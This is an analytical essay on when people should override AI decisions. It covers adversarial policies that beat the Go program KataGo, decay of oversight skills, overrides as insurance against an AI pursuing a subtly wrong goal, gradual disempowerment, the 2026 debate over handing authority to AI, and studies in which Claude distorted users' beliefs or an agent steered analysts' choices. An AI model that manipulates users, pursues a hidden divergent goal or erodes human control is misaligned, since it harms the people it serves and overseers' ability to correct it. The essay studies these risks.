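When an AI is very accurate, the standard people use to judge it may be less reliable than the AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right. Several of its answers had first counted as wrong, until the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions. If an AI is right 98% of the time and the answer key 95%, with independent errors, about 70 answers in 1,000 will be marked wrong, and about 49 of those will be right. A hospital that scores overrides by asking a second doctor might therefore credit many that made the diagnosis worse. A court doesn't have this problem if it checks whether the defendant appeared.

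AI's progress on problems with definite answers has not carried over to every kind of judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored close to chance and one below it. On this task, an expert who disagrees with the AI has good reason to keep her own view. However, the labels are opinions, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have worked, so a model could lose marks for disagreeing with experts who were wrong.

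An opponent can create unfamiliar cases on purpose, as research on the game of Go has shown. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. Its main method was to lead KataGo into building a ring of stones and then surround the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to recognise until too late. Human players could learn to use the same method. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them. Current programs may resist such attacks better, but only new attacks on them would show whether they do.

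This weakness matters for overrides wherever someone gains by fooling the model. A bank that tests its fraud detector on last year's transactions learns how it handles ordinary customers and old tricks. Thieves look for cases the detector handles badly, and once they find one that works, a case that was one in a thousand during testing may become common. An investigator who can recognise an odd pattern is then more useful than you would expect from the detector's average accuracy.

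### Keeping the skill to override

So far the person's accuracy has stayed fixed while the AI improves, but it may fall. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them. AI agents are systems that carry out many steps by themselves, such as writing and testing a program. The person in charge gets long records of what the agent did and repeated requests for approval, and eventually stops reading them closely. She also gets less practice because the agent does the work. Someone who starts a career with such tools may never acquire the skill.

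The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made an early version of this argument in 1983, when she pointed out that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite recent research in which experienced programmers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts work in routine cases and are most likely to fail in unfamiliar ones.

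The loss could be harmful where overrides are most useful. If lack of practice lowers the doctor's accuracy on patients with the unfamiliar condition from 80% to 60%, she will be right in 69% of her disagreements with the AI about those patients, down from 86%. She should still override the AI, but she will catch fewer of its errors, and she may not notice that her judgment has become less reliable.

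Mitchell and colleagues only review existing research, and much of the evidence concerns short tasks or people's own reports. It supports the worry that professional skill declines but doesn't show how fast. The weather forecasters are a partial counterexample. Novak and colleagues repeat a 2003 warning that forecasters might lose the ability to see when a model is wrong, but over the five years to 2012, forecasters nearly doubled their lead over the European model on next-day rainfall as the models they used improved. They had prompt feedback, and their managers encouraged them to start from the best model and change it only when they were confident.

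Most judges and caseworkers have no such feedback, but an employer can supply some of it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, training them to recognise fatigue, and designing systems that make them stop and think at important points. An employer could also regularly give staff cases without the AI's answer, including past failures, and then tell them how they did. The results would show whether people still outperform the current model in the cases where the rule lets them override it.

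## Retest as AI improves: disagreements about goals

More accurate AI can settle some disagreements about values as well as disagreements about facts. In an earlier example, 200 defendants a year, with an average 38% risk of missing court, fell between a tool's 30% line and a judge's 50% line. Suppose a new model correctly puts the risk at 5% for 124 of them and 92% for the other 76. Both lines now lead to the same decision for every defendant, because 5% is below both and 92% is above both. The judge objected to the tool because she weighed its two kinds of error differently, but this difference matters less when the new model makes few errors of either kind.

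Another judge thinks jailing anyone before trial does more harm than a missed hearing. If she rates the harm of jail at 10 and of a missed hearing at 7, she will release all 76 defendants even if she is certain each will miss court, so better predictions won't change her decision. As AI improves, courts should therefore expect fewer overrides from judges who only weigh the errors differently, but about as many from judges who want a different outcome.

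Some people expect AI to bring agreement about outcomes too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has predicted that ideology "will not survive the nature of this technology", because AI will disrupt work so badly that everyone will support measures such as wage insurance. In *The Post-Ideological Pose*, Brock (2026) objects that empirical inquiry can't settle how people should live together. He is right that knowing the consequences isn't enough to decide which ones to want. But Amodei was forecasting what people will agree on, and he may be right. If so, people would have reached the agreement themselves, which is different from an AI predicting it.

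### Predicting approval and getting it

A surgeon who is 99% sure that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her. She might refuse, and even if she wouldn't, the decision is hers. Doctors do act on predicted consent when a patient is unconscious and treatment can't wait, but only because nobody can ask her. Similarly, even if a poll the day before an election predicted the result perfectly, the election would still have to be held.

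Approval can also be a poor guide to what people value. Illingworth (2026), in *The AI You Like Most Is the One Taking Over Your Decisions*, describes an Anthropic study that searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the model had distorted what users believed, valued or did. Users approved of those conversations most. A system that learned to seek approval might produce more of them, so a better target is people's considered values, meaning what they would endorse if they knew the facts and had time to think.

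The best argument against value overrides is that officials often fail to apply their own considered values. Individual Texas magistrates were not always consistent, and an unrelated violent case could make the weaker bail judges stricter. An AI that had learned what a magistrate decides when she is rested and well informed might apply her values more faithfully than she does on a busy afternoon. If she overrode it, she would often be departing from her own values.

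An agency could test whether an AI predicts officials' considered verdicts better than hurried officials do. Suppose a panel of officials spends an hour on each of 100 cases, hears arguments on both sides and records its verdicts. An AI that has not seen the verdicts matches 88 of them, while officials working at their normal speed match 75. For cases like these, the AI would be a better guide to the panel's values than a hurried official, and the agency could reasonably require officials to explain any departure from the AI's verdict.

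There is little evidence on how such a test would turn out. In the closest study, by Baig and colleagues, the best model agreed with experts about AI safety research proposals less often than other people did. The experts had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, so the scores reflected considered judgment more than first impressions. But choosing a research proposal is very different from deciding whether to show mercy, and the people in the comparison were not rushed officials.

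Even an AI that passed the test would need new panels, because people's values change and new kinds of case arise. The agency could also use the AI's prediction without giving up the override. The agency could tell an official that the panel would probably have decided differently and ask her to look again, which takes a few minutes.

### Overrides as insurance

Value overrides can be worth keeping even if the AI usually applies people's values better than officials do, because there is a small chance that the AI's goal is badly wrong. People insure their houses against fire for a similar reason, although most never have one.

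The system's goal could be wrong because its developers failed to give it the one they intended. They shape its behaviour with examples and scores, and a system can do well on all of these while following a slightly different goal that later leads to different decisions. Nobody knows how likely this is. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote to the prime minister about the risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and there was no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

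The goal could also match what people want today when they are morally mistaken. Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967. An AI that had faithfully modelled the considered values of British officials in 1950 would probably have supported prosecuting it. *Value lock-in* happens when values become so entrenched that later generations can't change them. Moral progress has often begun with a minority who rejected what most people around them approved of, and a system that followed the majority would have overruled them.

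Let *g* be the chance that the goal is wrong, *c* the chance that people notice and correct it if it is, *H* the harm that the correction avoids, and *K* the harm done by mistaken overrides. Keeping the override is worthwhile when

*g* · *c* · *H* > *K*

In an invented example, a county uses an AI to divide home-care hours among 10,000 older people and expects to keep it for ten years. The AI's goal is to prevent hospital admissions, so it may neglect people who are lonely and housebound but unlikely to fall ill. The county thinks there is a 10% chance that the goal is seriously wrong, in which case 1,000 people a year will get too little care. If staff can override the AI, there is a 50% chance that the pattern of their overrides will reveal the problem and lead the county to correct it after two years.

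A correction would spare 1,000 people a year from poor care for eight years, or 8,000 person-years in total. The expected benefit of allowing overrides is 0.1 × 0.5 × 8,000 = 400 person-years. If mistaken overrides leave 20 people a year with too little care, or 200 person-years over the decade, the expected net benefit is 200 person-years. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

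| Change to the example | Expected benefit | Cost | Result of allowing overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 200 | 200 better |
| 2% chance that the goal is wrong | 80 | 200 | 120 worse |
| 10% chance of noticing and correcting it | 80 | 200 | 120 worse |
| Correction takes six years | 200 | 200 | even |
| 60 people a year harmed by mistaken overrides | 400 | 600 | 200 worse |
| The county keeps the system for 30 years | 1,400 | 600 | 800 better |

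In the last row, tripling the life of the system raises the ratio of benefit to cost only from 2 to about 2.3, because mistaken overrides also cause losses for the county every year. This limits the force of the lock-in argument, which people often make, that overrides are worth keeping because a wrong goal could last for generations. A long-lasting error strengthens the case for overrides much more if it becomes harder to reverse with time, or if the harm grows.

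The result depends equally on the chance that the goal is wrong and the chance that it gets corrected, but the county can do more about the chance of correction. It can run a drill in which staff use a test version with a deliberately flawed goal, then see whether anyone reports the flaw and whether managers act. In the heart-sound trial, only one participant in eight mentioned the failing system without prompting. If each of 20 care workers independently had the same chance of noticing a flawed goal, the chance that at least one would notice is 93%. But they may all miss it for the same reason, and even if one noticed, a manager would still have to believe that worker over a system with an excellent record.

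The county could also let staff record objections without changing the decision, and have a group review them for patterns. This would provide much of the warning that overrides do, without the mistaken overrides. It would not help anyone the AI was harming in the meantime, so the county should still allow overrides for grave, irreversible decisions. The objections would also be useless if the review group had no real power to change the AI's goal.

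Researchers who study *gradual disempowerment* worry that people will lose this kind of power bit by bit, without any AI seizing it. Governments and companies have reason to listen to people partly because they need them as workers and taxpayers. If AI does most of the work and the state is funded by taxes on AI companies' profits, that reason weakens. Companies that gain from replacing people can also spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. In the county, the right to object could remain in the rules long after people lost the ability to change how the AI allocates care. The value of *c* would fall towards zero, while staff kept making mistaken overrides.

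Critics of this argument doubt that institutions serve people well now. If the critics are right, preserving people's present influence achieves less than it seems to. However, an institution that no longer needed people would probably be even less likely to listen to those it already treats badly.

### When people impose worse values

The calculation so far assumes that staff change the goal only when it is wrong. History gives plenty of reason to doubt this. After the US Congress passed a harsh law on fugitive slaves in 1850, some northern juries refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape. In 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi used the same power to acquit two men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old. The men later admitted the killing to a magazine.

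Suppose that, if the county's goal is sound, there is a 5% chance that staff will persuade it to adopt a worse one, which does as much harm over eight years as a flawed original goal would have done. The expected harm is 0.9 × 0.05 × 8,000 = 360 person-years. Adding the 200 from mistaken overrides gives 560, which exceeds the benefit of 400. Overrides are worthwhile only if the chance of adopting a worse goal stays below about 3%. The limit is this low because a sound goal is nine times as likely as a flawed one, much as routine cases outnumber exceptions. The county can lower the risk by requiring public reasons for any change of goal and trying the change in one area first.

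Some people conclude that humans should hand certain decisions over to AI altogether. They have the strongest case when nearly everyone agrees on the outcome and the AI is much better at achieving it. For example, if self-driving cars cause far fewer deaths than human drivers, letting people drive leads to more deaths. Others accept a much wider handover only because they fear something worse. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone at a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying.

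### The dispute of November 2026

This disagreement became public on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Her sources were people familiar with discussions inside the company. She also cited a February interview in which Amodei favoured handing "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions to AI. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

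Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

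Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He argued that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He had a "mixed" view on letting AI do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accepted that some uses might need limits, including AI that builds the next generation of AI without enough supervision.

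All three men reject handing society over to AI, at least in public. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026) doubts Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, and argues that other Anthropic leaders have supported a handover more explicitly. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Mowshowitz thinks the problem is that no company has a workable alternative to a handover, except not building superintelligent AI.

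Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but less clear than it looks. A bail tool completes a task, but its 30% line also helps decide how many people go to jail. Designers of a self-driving car must decide how much risk to pedestrians is acceptable for a faster journey. A life-critical decision can also depend on values, as when a hospital has one liver and two patients. If AI completes thousands of tasks like these and nobody reviews the trade-offs built into them, it will have taken over a good deal of governing. For each task, it would help to ask who chose the trade-off and who can change it.

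On 30 November, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), proposes four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The first guardrail covers much of the insurance argument, since *c* is the chance that people notice a problem and correct it. But the statement doesn't explain how anyone would know that people could still do this.

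### An honest account of the consequences

People can't apply their values well if they have the wrong idea of what will happen. A care worker who wants to give a lonely man more hours needs to know what the extra visits would do for him and who would lose hours. If the AI forecasts only hospital admissions, it leaves out the benefit she cares about. It should forecast the main effects of both choices, including effects outside its own goal.

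The county also has to check these forecasts. Suppose the AI predicts that every 100 overrides in favour of lonely people will cause 12 extra hospital admissions among other people. If a comparison with similar people suggests that the real number is about 4, the AI has been overstating the harm by a factor of three. Some staff who gave way would have stood by their values if they had known this. Asking staff whether the AI's explanations were helpful would not reveal the problem, since people can find misleading explanations helpful.

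### Do experts still form their own view?

An override is also a weak check if the AI has shaped the judgment behind it. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, for a realistic statistical analysis. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, explains that the task was to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst made five choices between two reasonable options, such as whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour and did not tell the analysts.

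The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the draw gave each option an equal chance, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about 50% of the time. The agent's preference therefore changed about 36 decisions in every 100, or 72% of those where the analyst would otherwise have chosen the other option. Even so, about half of the analysts surveyed afterward rated the final recommendation as more their own idea than the AI's.

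Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent was not making a mistake, and one with no strong view lost little by agreeing. The study therefore measured the agent's influence on analysts, not their error rate, and doesn't show that experts would accept a bad choice 86% of the time. But many value judgments are choices between defensible options. Choosing between yield per hectare and yield per dollar, for example, partly means deciding what the programme is for. Predicted approval can also mislead, because an agent that predicted the analyst would approve of its choice would have been right 86% of the time, whichever option it favoured.

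Other research suggests that experts are often more stubborn than this. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier studies in which experts discounted even advice that was better than their own judgment. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but also made less effort when the AI was confident. So frequent overrides are not proof of careful, independent judgment.

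People seem to resist an AI's errors better when they have something to check its answer against. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit checked each case against a list of requirements and caught most of the AI's mistakes. By contrast, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model was unsure. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but did not clearly improve it where the model was wrong. Disagreements about values have no answer key, so people may find it even harder to notice that they have adopted the AI's view.

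One remedy is to record the person's decision before the AI can influence it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, that decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. In the heart-sound trial, forming a view first did not help, but participants could change their answers after seeing the AI's. When the disagreement is about values, the method would at least show how often people disagree with the AI before seeing its answer. An agency could use it on a random sample of cases, since using it on every case would be expensive.

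### Who has the authority to choose the goal?

A person can understand the consequences and think for herself but still have no right to impose her view. New York judges, for example, may not set bail on the grounds that they think a defendant is dangerous. A care worker can favour lonely people if the county's policy tells her to consider wellbeing. If the policy covers only health, she can object and press for a change, but she shouldn't quietly divide the care hours according to her own priorities.

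It is harder to say who should choose the goals of AI systems that affect everyone. Burnham favors "elected governments serving the public". Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, prefers a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for companies to build AI that replaces people, and that Amodei's support for democratic processes conflicts with his company's actions. On this view, voting on how an AI should behave comes too late if the public had no say in whether to build it.

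An assembly has time to hear evidence and argue, so its conclusions should be closer to people's considered values than a quick vote or a busy official's decision. But voters can't remove its members, and a judge or care worker can't follow its conclusions until someone with legal authority adopts them. The county could ask an assembly of residents, including people who receive care, what home care should achieve, and then have the elected council vote on the answer. If staff then kept overriding the AI for the same reason, the council could put that reason to the next assembly.
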